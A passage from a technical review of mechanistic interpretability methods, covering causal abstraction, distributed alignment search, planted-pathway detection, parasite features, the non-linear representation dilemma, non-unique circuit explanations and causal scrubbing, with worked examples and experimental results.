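They used two tasks: choosing "is" or "are" after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet", and choosing "he" or "she" after phrases like "The king from Paris said that". For each of about 1.4 million interventions, they checked whether switching the pathways off changed the answer. They labelled an intervention a wrong-mechanism success if it produced the predicted answer with the pathways on but the answer flipped with them off.

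Liu and Chen planted four kinds of pathway. The first consists of new units, the second drives one existing neuron and the third drives 64. These three push at least some units outside their normal range of activity. The fourth spreads its influence over 128 existing neurons and keeps each within its normal range, so only the combination of values is unusual.

The obvious detector measures how far the patched activation lies from natural activations at the same site. Liu and Chen proposed another, Hidden-Pathway Contribution, which examines what happens afterwards:

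1. For every MLP neuron in the layers after the site, record its range of activity at the final position over natural prompts that lead to the same answer as the patched run.
2. Repeat the patched run, and force each neuron that leaves its range back to the nearest value inside it, one layer at a time.
3. Measure how much of the logit difference between the two answers disappears, and divide by the typical logit difference on natural prompts.

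If the patched run favours "she" by 4, the clamped run favours it by 1 and the typical margin is 3, the score is (4 − 1)/3 = 1. This means that activity outside the normal range added as much to the margin as a natural prompt usually produces in total. The method needs no labels, so researchers can also use it on ordinary models.

Liu and Chen compared detectors by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which here is the probability that a detector scores a randomly chosen wrong-mechanism success higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Below 0.5, the detector tends to rank genuine successes as more suspicious than wrong-mechanism ones.

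| Planted pathway | Distance to nearest natural activation | Clamping | Clamping after projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some neurons leave their range, all models and tasks | 0.21–0.62 | 0.82–1.00 | 0.82–0.99 |
| All in range, both Pythia models | 0.25–0.54 | 0.59–0.70 | 0.73–0.85 |
| All in range, Qwen2.5-7B, verbs | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| All in range, Qwen2.5-7B, pronouns | 0.32 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
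| All in range, GPT-2, verbs | 0.37 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| All in range, GPT-2, pronouns | 0.46 | 0.54 | 0.57 |

Distance from natural activations fails badly as a test of whether a successful intervention uses the model's own mechanism. In the pronoun task, successes that used the wrong mechanism were closer to natural activations than genuine ones in every model. Liu and Chen suggest that a planted pathway lets a small change to the activations flip the decision, while a genuine success often requires a larger one. If so, the scores are this far below chance partly because of how strong they made the pathways, and natural pathways might not follow the same pattern.

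Clamping works well in the first row, but that case is easy. When a pathway is made of new units, their normal range is exactly zero, so clamping switches them off, which is almost the operation that defines the labels. Liu and Chen treat this result as a sanity check and the in-range pathways as the real test.

The last column gives results for a variant that first moves each layer's activations towards combinations seen in similar natural runs. It helps in the Pythia models and in one Qwen task, but no detector was reliably better than guessing on the Qwen pronoun task, so the in-range problem is still unsolved. Small differences in the table mean little, because running one GPT-2 experiment on different hardware changed some of these scores by as much as 0.21.

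### What DAS does when a shortcut exists

The planted pathways also show what an optimised search does when a hidden route is available. Liu and Chen trained one-direction DAS on the modified models and counted how many of its successes got more than half of their margin from a planted pathway. For the three kinds that push neurons out of range, the shares were:

| Model | Pronoun task | Verb task |
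|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 90–95% | 0.2–7% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 81–91% | 17–26% |
| Pythia-6.9B | 86–97% | 46–47% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 95–100% | 47–76% |

DAS finds whichever solution most easily minimises its loss. GPT-2 represents grammatical number strongly enough that DAS usually found the model's own mechanism in the verb task, but in the pronoun task it found the shortcut in every model. A high IIA in these runs would not have been evidence about the model's own mechanism.

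Liu and Chen also ran a restricted version of DAS that could not use the 32 main directions of variation at the site or the direction that DAS had learned in the unmodified model. If those directions contain the real signal, the restricted version should fail. It still succeeded on 8 to 26% of pronoun examples when out-of-range pathways were present, and most of these successes depended on those pathways.

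In GPT-2, penalising DAS for producing unusual activity in later layers cut the share of pronoun-task successes that relied on planted pathways from nearly 100% to under 5%. The overall success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. When DAS can't access the real signal, the penalty can only make false successes rarer, so the restricted version's remaining successes still relied almost entirely on the planted pathways.

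### How often unmodified models show the problem

Liu and Chen then applied the clamping test to the original models, adding the two-name sentences as a third task for every model except Pythia-1.4B. They measured the share of successful interventions in which out-of-range activity supplied more than one typical margin. This share was at most 0.8% in any model and task for whole-state patching, average-difference patching and DAS, and it was zero in Qwen2.5-7B.

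In Pythia-6.9B, even restricted DAS showed no sign of a problem. With only one main direction of variation excluded, it succeeded on 24 to 33% of examples, and none of its 2,232 successes crossed the threshold. This is probably because the real signal occupies more than one or two directions, so the restricted search could still find some of it.

Qwen2.5-7B was the exception. With one or four directions excluded, about 30% of restricted DAS successes in the verb task crossed the threshold (49 of 154 and 47 of 155), as did 12 to 14% in the pronoun task. All of these cases occurred at the final token in layer 20 and involved normally active neurons that the intervention had driven beyond their usual range. Liu and Chen call these cases candidates because the mechanism can't be confirmed without a planted pathway. Clamping can also exaggerate the dependence if later layers react to the clamping.

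The low figures for standard interventions are reassuring only about pathways the test can detect. In the models with planted pathways, the test caught 80 to 94% of wrong-mechanism successes at the same threshold when neurons left their range, but at most 2.6% when they all stayed within it. The test covers only MLP neurons at the final position, so it would also miss a pathway through attention or at another token. Liu and Chen patched the residual stream throughout, which Makelov and colleagues recommend as the safer site, so their results do not show how often DAS would find an imitation inside an MLP block.

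### Parasite features

The imitation in the three-unit network needed a unit that affects nothing and a unit that never varies. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show in *Parasite Features* that an imitation can work without either. It needs only one direction that separates the inputs by some property and another that steers the output, even if the model uses both for unrelated purposes. An alignment map can join the two into what they call a parasite feature, which then appears to be a variable that the model computes.

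Their main example is a rule that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects take plural ones, which no competent model of English would follow. By this rule, "The man next to the counter" continues with "is" and "The woman next to the counter" with "are". A model that has learned English represents gender, which it needs for pronouns, and can switch a verb between singular and plural, but English does not require it to choose the verb form based on the subject's gender.

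A simplified version with two coordinates shows how a linear map makes the connection. Let $g$ be −1 for masculine and 1 for feminine subjects, and let the verb be plural whenever $s$ is positive. Both subjects are singular, so "man" gives the state $(g, s) = (-1, -1)$ and "woman" gives $(1, -1)$. Now re-express the state as

$$z_1 = g + \tfrac{1}{2}s, \qquad z_2 = g$$

and treat $z_1$ as the supposed variable. Take the "man" sentence as the base and the "woman" sentence as the source:

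1. The base has $z = (-1.5, -1)$ and the source has $z = (0.5, 1)$.
2. Copying $z_1$ from the source gives $(0.5, -1)$.
3. Converting back gives $g = -1$ and $s = 2(z_1 - z_2) = 3$.

The subject is still masculine, but $s$ is now positive and the verb becomes "are". The map turned a difference in gender into movement along the direction that controls number.

Standard DAS learns a rotation, which can't quite do this here. A rotation has to read and write along the same direction, so it can add at most half of the difference in $g$ to $s$. That would raise $s$ from −1 only to 0, the boundary between singular and plural. The more general linear map can amplify the difference enough to move $s$ past that boundary.

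Sutter and colleagues prove that an invertible linear map of this kind exists whenever three conditions hold:

- Some direction steers the output. Activations far enough along it in one sense give one answer, and those far enough in the opposite sense give the other.
- Some direction separates the inputs, with a clear gap between those that have the property and those that lack it.
- Inputs of the same class lie close together along the separating direction, compared with how far the activations are from the thresholds for steering. The two directions must also not be parallel.

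The last condition is needed because the map amplifies every difference along the separating direction. It must make the difference between the classes large enough to change the output while keeping differences within a class too small to do so. None of the conditions requires the model to connect the two directions in its own computation. Sutter and colleagues also prove a version for rotations under stricter conditions, so restricting DAS to rotations makes parasite features harder to produce but does not rule them out. Their maps are far simpler than the unrestricted non-linear ones discussed in the next section.

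The experiments used a rotation followed by a general linear map on just two of the rotated coordinates, then swapped one of the two resulting coordinates. For the false grammatical rule, this gave strong control over the verb in Pythia-1B, while plain rotations had a weaker effect.

With only two coordinates, Sutter and colleagues could map the model's behaviour across the whole plane by moving activations to different points and recording how the output changed. For the false rule, masculine and feminine prompts separated along one diagonal of the plane, while singular and plural outputs separated along the other. For genuine subject-verb agreement, singular and plural prompts already lay in the regions where the model produces the matching verbs. Researchers can use this to check a learned variable, since inputs that naturally have a given value should lie where the model produces the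 matching output.

### The carry in two-digit addition

The false grammatical rule is harmless because nobody would propose it as an account of a real model. Sutter and colleagues found a more worrying case in two-digit addition, where a carry variable is a sensible hypothesis and a published benchmark had proposed one. The proposed algorithm carries a 1 into the tens when the last digits add up to more than 9, so 27 + 64 = 91 has a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 does not. Copying the carry value from the second problem into the first should therefore change 91 to 81.

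Llama-3.1-8B solves these problems almost perfectly, but DAS with rotations could not find the carry in the model's residual stream. DAS did find it with the extra linear step, and the swaps worked best in layer 20 at the last token of the prompt. A researcher who looked only at the accuracy of the swaps might conclude that the residual stream had always contained the carry and that earlier searches had used too simple a map.

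In the plane, however, problems with and without a carry separated along one diagonal, and movement along the other raised or lowered the answer by 10, as with the false grammatical rule. Sutter and colleagues then removed the plane from the residual stream and let the model continue. If Llama used this plane to carry, its accuracy at addition should have fallen. Accuracy was 98.8%, against 99.1% for the intact model. Removing random planes instead left it at 99.12% on average (±0.13 points), so the learned plane may matter slightly more than a random one, but the model can evidently add without it.

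Sutter and colleagues caution that this is strong evidence rather than proof, because language models can compensate for parts that researchers remove. Llama might normally use the plane and fall back on another copy of the carry when the plane is removed. A further experiment makes the parasitic reading more likely. They trained maps that used the presence of a carry to shift the answer by amounts other than 10, and these worked too. No method of addition shifts the answer by another amount because of a carry, so in those cases at least, the connection must have come from the map.

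Despite this result, Llama could have a carry variable that it represents non-linearly or at another site. Checking whether the patched activations diverged from natural ones might not have revealed that the patch relied on the steering direction, because the model also uses that direction on some ordinary inputs. A patch can therefore produce an activation like one that occurs naturally on a different problem.

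## How flexible the mapping may be, and whether the explanation is unique

The map that produced the false carry was linear, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible map, and a non-linear map can itself compute part of the algorithm.

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate this with a circuit for the equality task. It computes two values from the four inputs and outputs the second:

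$$D_1 = [A_1 = A_2], \qquad D_2 = \big[[A_1 = A_2] = [A_3 = A_4]\big], \qquad C = D_2$$

The usual algorithm has a variable $B_2$ for whether the second pair matches, and the circuit has no such variable. But we can calculate one by setting $B_1 = D_1$ and $B_2 = [D_1 = D_2]$. This re-expression is invertible, since $D_2 = [B_1 = B_2]$, so it counts as an alignment map. Take (1, 1, 0, 1) as the base and any source whose first pair differs:

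1. On the base, $D_1 = 1$ and $D_2 = 0$, which translates to $B_1 = 1$ and $B_2 = 0$.
2. Copying $B_1 = 0$ from the source gives $B_1 = 0$ and $B_2 = 0$.
3. Converting back gives $D_1 = 0$ and $D_2 = 1$, so the circuit outputs 1, as the algorithm predicts.

Every other swap works too, so the IIA is 100%. Yet $D_1$ has no influence on the circuit's output. The algorithm's last step, comparing $B_1$ and $B_2$, happens in the conversion back to $D_2$.

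### Any algorithm in any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no limit on the map's complexity, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

1. The inputs are countable, meaning that one could number them 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of text, because every text is a finite string of tokens from a finite vocabulary.
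2. No layer loses information about the input. Two different inputs always produce different activations.
3. Every output is reachable from every layer. For each possible answer, some activation vector at that layer makes the remaining layers give that answer.
4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables in the order in which the algorithm computes them. Each variable needs a neuron of its own, and every layer needs a spare one.
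5. The network solves the task, with the right answer on every input.

The proof builds the map. Its main idea is visible in a single layer with one variable and two coordinates:

1. Number the inputs. Each has its own activation vector, so the map can send the vector for input $n$ to the new coordinates $(n, n)$. The first coordinate stands for the variable. It identifies the whole input, so it also determines the variable's value.
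2. Copy the first coordinate from input 3 into a run on input 1. The result is (3, 1), which no input produces, so the map is free to convert it back to any activation vector not yet in use.
3. Run the algorithm on input 1 with the variable's value from input 3, and note the answer.
4. Choose an activation vector that makes the network give this answer, and let (3, 1) convert back to it. A slightly different vector gives the same answer, so there are always enough unused vectors.

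The map cannot be chosen this freely for an unmixed pair like (1, 1), because the pair must convert back to the original activations. The network's own answer must therefore already be correct, which is why the fifth assumption is needed. For deeper algorithms, the proof repeats the construction layer by layer and uses the spare neurons to carry the earlier values forward.

The resulting map is a lookup table. With 1,000 inputs it needs 999,000 entries for the mixed pairs, and filling in each one requires running the algorithm. The perfect IIA then shows only that the network can produce each answer. Sutter and colleagues call the construction a form of extreme overfitting. It is still a stronger result than the old argument about rocks, because the table also gets the counterfactuals right.

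### The assumption most open to doubt

Sutter and colleagues identify the second and third assumptions as the strong ones. The third can fail in language models with large vocabularies, because the last matrix may have too few dimensions for every token to be able to get the highest score. But a test with two possible answers only requires that each of those two can get the highest score, so this matters little in most experiments.

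The second assumption is more doubtful, because functions like ReLU can discard information. For example, the first hidden layer of the hand-built equality network from the section on causal abstraction is (0, 0, 0, 1) for both (1, 1, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0, 1). If the proposed algorithm stores the first object and makes all its comparisons later, setting the stored object to 0 should change the answer to "true" for the first input, whose first pair no longer matches, and leave it at "false" for the second. The network is in the same state for both inputs, so no map, however complex, can produce both answers.

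Sutter and colleagues prove that the assumption holds with probability 1 for transformers with random weights, provided that activations are real numbers of unlimited precision. They have no such proof for trained networks. In an equality network they trained, they compared the activations for 1.28 million inputs and found no two alike. However, the smallest distance in their samples shrank from about 0.085 between inputs to 0.0003 between activations in the third layer. A map would need to be very finely tuned to use information that survives only in differences this small.

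### What trained maps find

A proof that a map exists doesn't mean that gradient descent can find it. Sutter and colleagues therefore trained maps of increasing complexity. The simplest left the neurons as they were, and the next was an orthogonal matrix, as in DAS. The most complex were reversible networks, or RevNets, which split a vector into halves $u$ and $v$ and compute

$$u' = u + F(v), \qquad v' = v + G(u')$$

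Here $F$ and $G$ are small neural networks. Subtracting $G(u')$ from $v'$ and then $F(v)$ from $u'$ recovers the original vector exactly, so stacking many such layers gives a flexible map that is still invertible.

The network trained on the equality task had three hidden layers of 16 units and an accuracy above 99%. With orthogonal matrices as the mapping, the IIA for the algorithm with $B_1$ and $B_2$ dropped sharply in the third layer, as it had in the original DAS experiments. With a ten-layer RevNet as the mapping, the IIA was close to perfect in every layer. The conclusion that the two equality values are no longer available by the third layer therefore holds only for linear maps.

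They then tried a network with random weights. The most complex map reached an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of more than 80% at the first layer, compared with about 50% for guessing.

No map worked for the hypothesis that the network stores the identity of the first object. Accuracy stayed near 50%, even with RevNets. Sutter and colleagues suspected that their RevNet was too small to represent the map in the proof. When they trained it on 1.28 million swaps, it got at most 55% of those same swaps right, but when they trained it on only 1,000, it got more than 99% right, as one would expect of a lookup table with limited capacity.

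The second set of experiments tested four Pythia language models, with 31 to 410 million parameters, on the two-name task. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second of the two people introduced. Only the models with 160 and 410 million parameters learned the task. With RevNets, the IIA was near-perfect for all four models when their weights were random. It was lower for the two smallest models after full training, possibly because their activations had become so similar that the map could not extract the necessary information.

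The random networks and the two small Pythia models cannot do their tasks, so they violate the fifth assumption. Their scores are empirical findings that the theorem does not cover. These scores are possible because a swap mixes two different sentences, and the map can then steer the mixed state towards the right name even if the model would have produced the wrong one for either sentence alone.

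### The dilemma

Researchers may miss real structure if they allow only linear maps, but if they allow any map, they will find structure even in networks that have none. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. The same problem arose earlier with probes, and researchers never agreed on how complex a probe should be.

A mapping limited to rotations can miss information in at least some networks. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite experiments by Csordás and colleagues on small recurrent networks that repeat a sequence of symbols. The direction of a vector encodes the symbol, and its order of magnitude encodes the position. If the scale were 1 for the first position and 0.1 for the second, a symbol that appeared in both would give 1.1 along its direction. Both values lie along the same direction, so no rotation can put them in separate coordinates.

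The evidence for non-linear representations is weaker in language models. Researchers have found days of the week arranged in a circle and numbers along a helix, but a linear subspace of a few dimensions can contain either shape. Geiger, Harding and Icard knew of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents non-linearly. So far, the risk of false positives is better documented in these models than the risk of false negatives.

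### Restricting the map

Sutter and colleagues advise using linear maps when there is reason to believe that the features in question are linear. One of their own experiments shows the benefit. They used a task with three pairs of objects, in which $P$, $Q$ and $R$ stand for whether the first, second and third pair match. Two algorithms give the same answers:

$$(P \wedge Q) \vee (Q \wedge R) \qquad \text{and} \qquad Q \wedge (P \vee R)$$

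The first algorithm computes the two brackets and checks whether either is true, while the second computes $Q$ and the bracket and checks whether both are true. Sutter and colleagues used interchange intervention training to make one network follow the first algorithm and another follow the second. In the layer they had trained for this purpose, linear maps gave the correct algorithm a perfect score in each network and the wrong one about 75% and 65%. When they used RevNets instead of linear maps, the difference almost disappeared.

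The training had placed the variables in particular neurons, so linear maps were bound to do well. In an ordinary network, restricting the search to linear maps assumes that the network encodes information linearly, and a failed search could mean either that the variable is absent or that it is encoded nonlinearly. Linear maps can also find spurious variables, as the false carry showed. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter and colleagues still recommend more expressive maps where simple ones fail, as long as researchers check whether the resulting pathway is spurious.

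Other restrictions have the same partial effect. *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) acknowledges that a consistency score cannot by itself rule out maps made complex enough to pass. It lists three safeguards that it says reduce the problem without eliminating it: giving each high-level variable a separate group of low-level variables, penalising maps that ignore real causal influences, and intervening on several variables at once.

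Geiger, Harding and Icard object to making any restriction on the mapping part of the definition of implementation. They hold that a causal explanation should show us how to control a system and what would happen if things were different, and that even the strangest map does both perfectly. This seems too generous to the map in the proof, because we can build it only if we have already worked out the algorithm's answer for every pair of inputs. The control it offers therefore gives us no new information about the network.

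### Penalising complexity

A complexity penalty would discount a high IIA more if the map that achieved it was more complicated. Research on probes offers several versions. One can subtract the map's accuracy on arbitrary labels, plot accuracy against complexity, or measure how many bits it takes to describe the map together with its remaining errors. The last version would rule out the lookup table, because its description grows with the square of the number of inputs.

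The Pythia results suggest that the complexity of the mapping is informative. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer RevNet gave near-perfect IIA throughout training and even before training began, so its IIA was unrelated to the model's own performance. RevNets with one or two layers reached that level only later, and a linear map (an orthogonal matrix) came close only at the end of training. The model started to learn the task at around step 3,000, and the linear map's IIA followed its performance fairly closely.

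Sutter and colleagues have the intuition that the linear map is the right one here, but say they cannot justify it formally. They also say that the linear map's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so the linear map may have learned part of the task too. Nobody has a principled rule for how much an extra layer must improve accuracy to be worth adding. Reporting the whole curve alongside the same curve for a random network at least lets readers see how much of the score could have come from the map.

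### Requiring the explanation to generalise

The remaining reply, which Geiger, Harding and Icard defend, is to ask whether the explanation still works on inputs unlike those used to find it. They accept that, under the theorem's assumptions, a network implements every suitable algorithm, but deny that every such implementation explains what the network does. For a single, fully listed set of inputs and outputs, they think a map that gives perfect control is about as good an explanation as one could ask for. But researchers rarely want to explain such a set; they see a small sample of a system's behaviour and want to know what it will do elsewhere, including after further training, and the task often has no sharp boundary.

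Their example is a child who can judge whether two pairs of shapes or faces show the same relation. If the child uses the equality algorithm, it should also work for arrows, provided the child can tell up from down. If the child fails with arrows, the internal state that seemed to represent sameness represented it only within a limited domain. A lookup table has no entries for arrows, so it gives no prediction about how the child will do with them.

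Sutter and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the 410-million-parameter Pythia model. In their main experiments, the training and test data shared names but no sentences. When they tested on names that were not in the training data, the RevNet no longer worked on the model with random weights. On the fully trained model, the RevNet still scored perfectly, and the linear map scored reasonably well.

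This result separates the random model from the trained one, which ordinary IIA had failed to do. It also shows that "unseen data" is too vague a standard, because the random model passed with new sentences but failed with new names. It doesn't show which map is right for the trained model, since both maps transferred. A transfer test can also miss a wrong mechanism, since the imitation direction in GPT-2's MLP block worked with new names too.

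*Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) used proposed causal mechanisms inside a language model to predict whether it would answer correctly, on tasks that included symbol manipulation, knowledge retrieval and following instructions. One method, counterfactual simulation, checks whether the mechanism's key variables are present when the model processes an input. Another, value probing, reads the values of those variables and predicts from them. Both did well on familiar kinds of input, and on unfamiliar kinds they beat methods that use internal features regardless of their causal role.

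Geiger, Harding and Icard describe one variation of the price task in which the model may see the price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira. The currency makes no difference to the comparison. Roughly, the model answers correctly when it fits the new input into the mechanism it already has.

These results are the best support for generalisation as a criterion, because the explanations predicted something that researchers had not used to find them. However, the results come only from linear maps. To show that the criterion can replace a restriction on the map, someone would have to repeat the predictions using spurious variables from flexible maps and find that those variables predict worse. Geiger, Harding and Icard expect the right restriction to differ between tasks and between kinds of system, such as brains and artificial networks.

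### Thousands of explanations for one small network

Even a rigid mapping can allow more than one explanation. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this with networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one input is true.

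Several algorithms compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is true and that they are not both true. Another checks whether only the first input is true and whether only the second is true, then accepts either case. The two algorithms have different intermediate variables, so they conflict as accounts of what happens inside the network.

Méloux and colleagues searched in both of the directions that researchers commonly take:

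- Starting from the network, they listed every sub-network, or circuit, that computes XOR perfectly when everything else is removed. They then looked for every way to label its neurons as logic gates that is consistent with the activations. They found 85 circuits with an average of 535.8 labellings each, or 45,543 explanations in total.
- Starting from the algorithm, they took two candidates and tried to match their variables to groups of neurons. They found 159 matches with an IIA of 100%, and both algorithms had some.

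Several labellings are possible because activations can take more than two values. A neuron that adds two binary inputs, for example, has the value 0, 1 or 2. If we count 1 and 2 as true, it computes "or", and if we count only 2 as true, it computes "and".

As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the second. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and groups of neurons, and none had exactly one labelled circuit. The circuit counts are underestimates because the search skipped circuits that used most of the network.

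In another sense, the counts exaggerate the disagreement. They treat two circuits as different even if one merely includes an extra harmless connection, and most researchers would consider these one explanation. XOR also has only four possible inputs apart from noise, so few cases could rule out an explanation. When Méloux and colleagues trained networks to compute several logic gates at once, the number of explanations per gate fell, although it stopped falling significantly after four gates. Language models perform far more tasks but are also far larger, and nobody can enumerate their circuits to find out which difference matters more.

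Méloux and colleagues also examined one larger network, which they trained to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones. It has two layers of 128 neurons followed by a much narrower part. In the narrow part alone, they found 3,209 circuits that preserve the network's behaviour. Each circuit also works with the wide layers left intact, so the whole network has at least 3,209 such circuits.

### Whether an explanation needs to be unique

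It is normal for a behaviour to have several explanations at different levels of detail, like the two successful algorithms for Alpaca's price task. Méloux and colleagues excluded such cases by design. Their competing explanations explain the same behaviour at the same level of detail, but differ in the algorithm or in where the network carries it out.

Méloux and colleagues leave open whether non-uniqueness is a defect. For someone who wants only to predict or control a network, any explanation that lets them do so is good enough. In physics, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics use different basic quantities but make the same predictions. Méloux and colleagues suggest that explanations of neural networks may be underdetermined by the evidence in the same way.

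Two algorithms that both have an IIA of 100% can both correctly describe what certain interventions do, but neither result supports the stronger claim that the network uses one algorithm and not the other. This matters in practice if, for example, someone disables the neurons that one explanation identifies and the behaviour continues through the neurons that the other identifies.

Preferring the simplest explanation would rule out some candidates, but in Méloux and colleagues' experiments it did not narrow them to one. They also doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to reject a completely different explanation. They see more promise in checking each explanation against several independent criteria and in stricter causal tests, which would also require evidence that the parts left out of an explanation have no effect.

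Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, test whether two models share an explanation without having to specify it. Their method makes variants of each model by altering parts outside the circuit responsible for the task, which should leave the algorithm unchanged. It then measures similarity by how well a linear transformation can turn one model's activations into another's. If a model is no more similar to its own variants than to the other model, the two probably share an algorithm, and their score is close to 1. If its own variants are always more similar, the score is 0.

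To test the score, Sun and Toneva wrote six procedures for deciding whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two count duplicates. They used 100 transformers for each procedure. Pairs of transformers that used the same procedure scored high, pairs that used different sorting procedures averaged 0.43, and pairs that combined a sorting procedure with a counting one averaged 0.01. On the two-name task, GPT-2 and Pythia models scored 0.13 with each other, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier studies, which found one circuit in two sizes of GPT-2 and a different one throughout the Pythia family.

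The language model result is harder to interpret than the one for number lists. Models from one family share an architecture and training data, which could make their activations similar even if their algorithms differed. To use the method, researchers must also know which parts lie outside the circuit, and its measure of similarity assumes that the relevant information is linear. The method can show that an explanation of a small model probably also applies to a large one, but if the small model has thousands of explanations, researchers still have to choose among them.

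## What a single accuracy score leaves out

Most of the experiments so far report an IIA, the share of swaps after which the network gives the output the algorithm predicts. A middling IIA, such as 0.78, could mean that the failures are scattered at random, or that the explanation is right about most inputs and wrong about the rest. The network might also depend on components that the explanation treats as irrelevant and that the swaps never change. And because the score comes from a sample of swaps, a different sample could have given 0.70 or 0.84.

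### Finding the inputs that fail

*Bucketing the Good Apples* sorts inputs by how well they swap with one another:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly, so that failures reflect on the explanation and not on the network.
2. Find an alignment for a variable, for example with DAS or whole-state patching.
3. Swap every two inputs in both directions. Draw a graph of the inputs, with a line between two of them if both swaps give the predicted output, and look for a large group in which at least 98% of the pairs are connected.
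4. Train a classifier to predict which group an input belongs to, and test it on new inputs.

Finding the largest such group is computationally hard, so the search grows groups one input at a time from each of the ten best-connected inputs. A group may have up to 2% of its lines missing, so that a few chance failures do not break it up.

The main example is GPT-2 small, fine-tuned to evaluate the formula (o1 and o2) or o3 on six tokens. o1 and o2 are each true when two particular tokens differ, and o3 is true when two others match. The model reached 99.7% accuracy. The first hypothesis had one variable, the final answer, so a swap should make the model give the source's answer. DAS found a direction with an IIA of about 0.78 in layer 7, at a token before the one where the model answers.

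This direction turned out to carry only o3. After a swap, the model therefore combines the source's o3 with the base's "o1 and o2", and the result depends on which inputs are involved:

| "o1 and o2" in the source | "o1 and o2" in the base | Model's output | Predicted output | Swaps that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False | False | Source's o3 | Source's o3 | All |
| True | True | True | True | All |
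| True | False | Source's o3 | True | Half |
| False | True | True | Source's o3 | Half |

When "o1 and o2" is false, the answer is o3, so a direction that carries o3 can be mistaken for one that carries the answer. If o1, o2 and o3 are independent and each is true half the time, the four rows average to 13/16, or about 0.81, which is close to the 0.78 that DAS reached. Consistent with this, the graph split into two groups according to whether "o1 and o2" was true, and swaps worked well within each group but badly between them. Classifiers could assign new inputs to the right group using either the truth values of o1, o2 and o3 or sparse autoencoder features at the site.

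The split suggested adding "o1 and o2" as a separate variable. DAS located this variable almost perfectly at one site and less well at an earlier one. Repeating the procedure at the earlier site produced groups that differed in o1. *Bucketing the Good Apples* concludes that the model computes the formula as written, rather than as the equivalent (o1 or o3) and (o2 or o3). Searching for "o1 or o3" at the same sites would have tested the alternative more directly. The groups were easy to name because the researchers had written the formula themselves.

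The second experiment gave Gemma-2-2B-Instruct ten sentences such as "John fills a cup with beer" and asked who had filled a particular container. The hypothesis was that the model finds the position of the right sentence, then retrieves the name from that position. If so, patching in a state from a prompt about the third sentence should make the model give the third name in the base prompt. This worked for only some positions, and 24% of the pairs among 512 prompts were connected. The well-connected group consisted mainly of questions about the first three sentences and the last one.

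A classifier that used only the sentence's position selected inputs on which 90% of swaps succeeded. One that used sparse autoencoder features reached 98%, so position does not fully determine where the hypothesis holds. A classifier can also raise the success rate by accepting fewer inputs, so researchers should report the share of inputs it accepts alongside that rate.

The third experiment used RAVEL to test whether a subspace in Llama-3.1-8B carries a city's language. The IIA on held-out pairs was only 14.3%, but the graph contained one dense group of English-speaking cities and another of Spanish-speaking ones, each with an IIA of about 98%. *Bucketing the Good Apples* infers that the subspace separates a few major languages but does not represent language in general. However, when two cities share a language, the predicted output after a swap is the answer the model would have given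 without the swap. A subspace with no effect would therefore pass those swaps and produce the same two groups. The 98% is not evidence that the subspace represents English or Spanish, though the graph does show that the alignment fails when the languages differ.

### Different algorithms for different inputs

Pîslar and colleagues use similar graphs to combine several algorithms into one explanation. When they tested GPT-2 small on adding three numbers, no hypothesis about a partial sum was fully accurate in the middle layers. They therefore let the explanation vary with the input, so that a layer might hold the sum of the first two numbers for some problems and only the third number for others. They assign inputs that fit none of the candidates to a trivial model, which computes the answer in one step and so doesn't explain how the network reaches it.

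This gives two figures, faithfulness, which is the IIA, and strength, which is the share of inputs not left to the trivial model. After the researcher chooses a minimum IIA, the procedure finds, for each algorithm, a large set of inputs on which it meets that minimum. It keeps the algorithm with the largest set and repeats the search on the remaining inputs. A lower minimum lets the explanation cover more inputs but allows more failures.

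Pîslar and colleagues also tested a logic task with 64 possible inputs, such as "not (not X and Y)". A network could evaluate the inner expression first and then negate it, or convert the formula to "X or not Y" and evaluate that. In layer 10, no single algorithm they compared covered more than half of the inputs with an IIA of 100%, but one combination of algorithms covered 75% and another covered 88%. At a minimum IIA of 80%, single algorithms covered every input too, so the combinations had no advantage.

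A combination always covers at least as many inputs as its best part, because the procedure starts with that part and only adds to it. The size of the gain therefore matters most, and it is large here. But the procedure assigned inputs to algorithms using the same swaps that produced the score, and each algorithm's score counts only swaps among its own inputs. The procedure also produces only a list of inputs, with no rule for predicting which algorithm the network would use on a new one. In a task with more inputs, the classifier from *Bucketing the Good Apples* could supply and test such a rule.

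### Causal scrubbing

An interchange intervention changes the activations that stand for a variable and leaves everything else as it was on the base input, so components outside the explanation contribute as usual. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) describes a method that replaces their activations too. The method treats a hypothesis as a list of permitted replacements. Under the hypothesis that a component represents only whether a number exceeds 3, its activation on one input with a number above 3 should work just as well on any other such input. Under the hypothesis that the component is irrelevant, its activation from any input should work.

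The method makes all these replacements at once:

1. Pick a random reference input, and start at the network's output.
2. For each component that, according to the hypothesis, feeds into the current one, pick a random input on which the corresponding variable has the same value as on the reference.
3. Repeat step 2 for the components that feed into that component, with the newly picked input as the reference. Continue back to the network's inputs.
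4. Wherever the hypothesis says that a component does not matter, use its activation on a random input.
5. Compute the output from this mixture and compare it with the correct answer for the original reference input. Average the loss over many repetitions.

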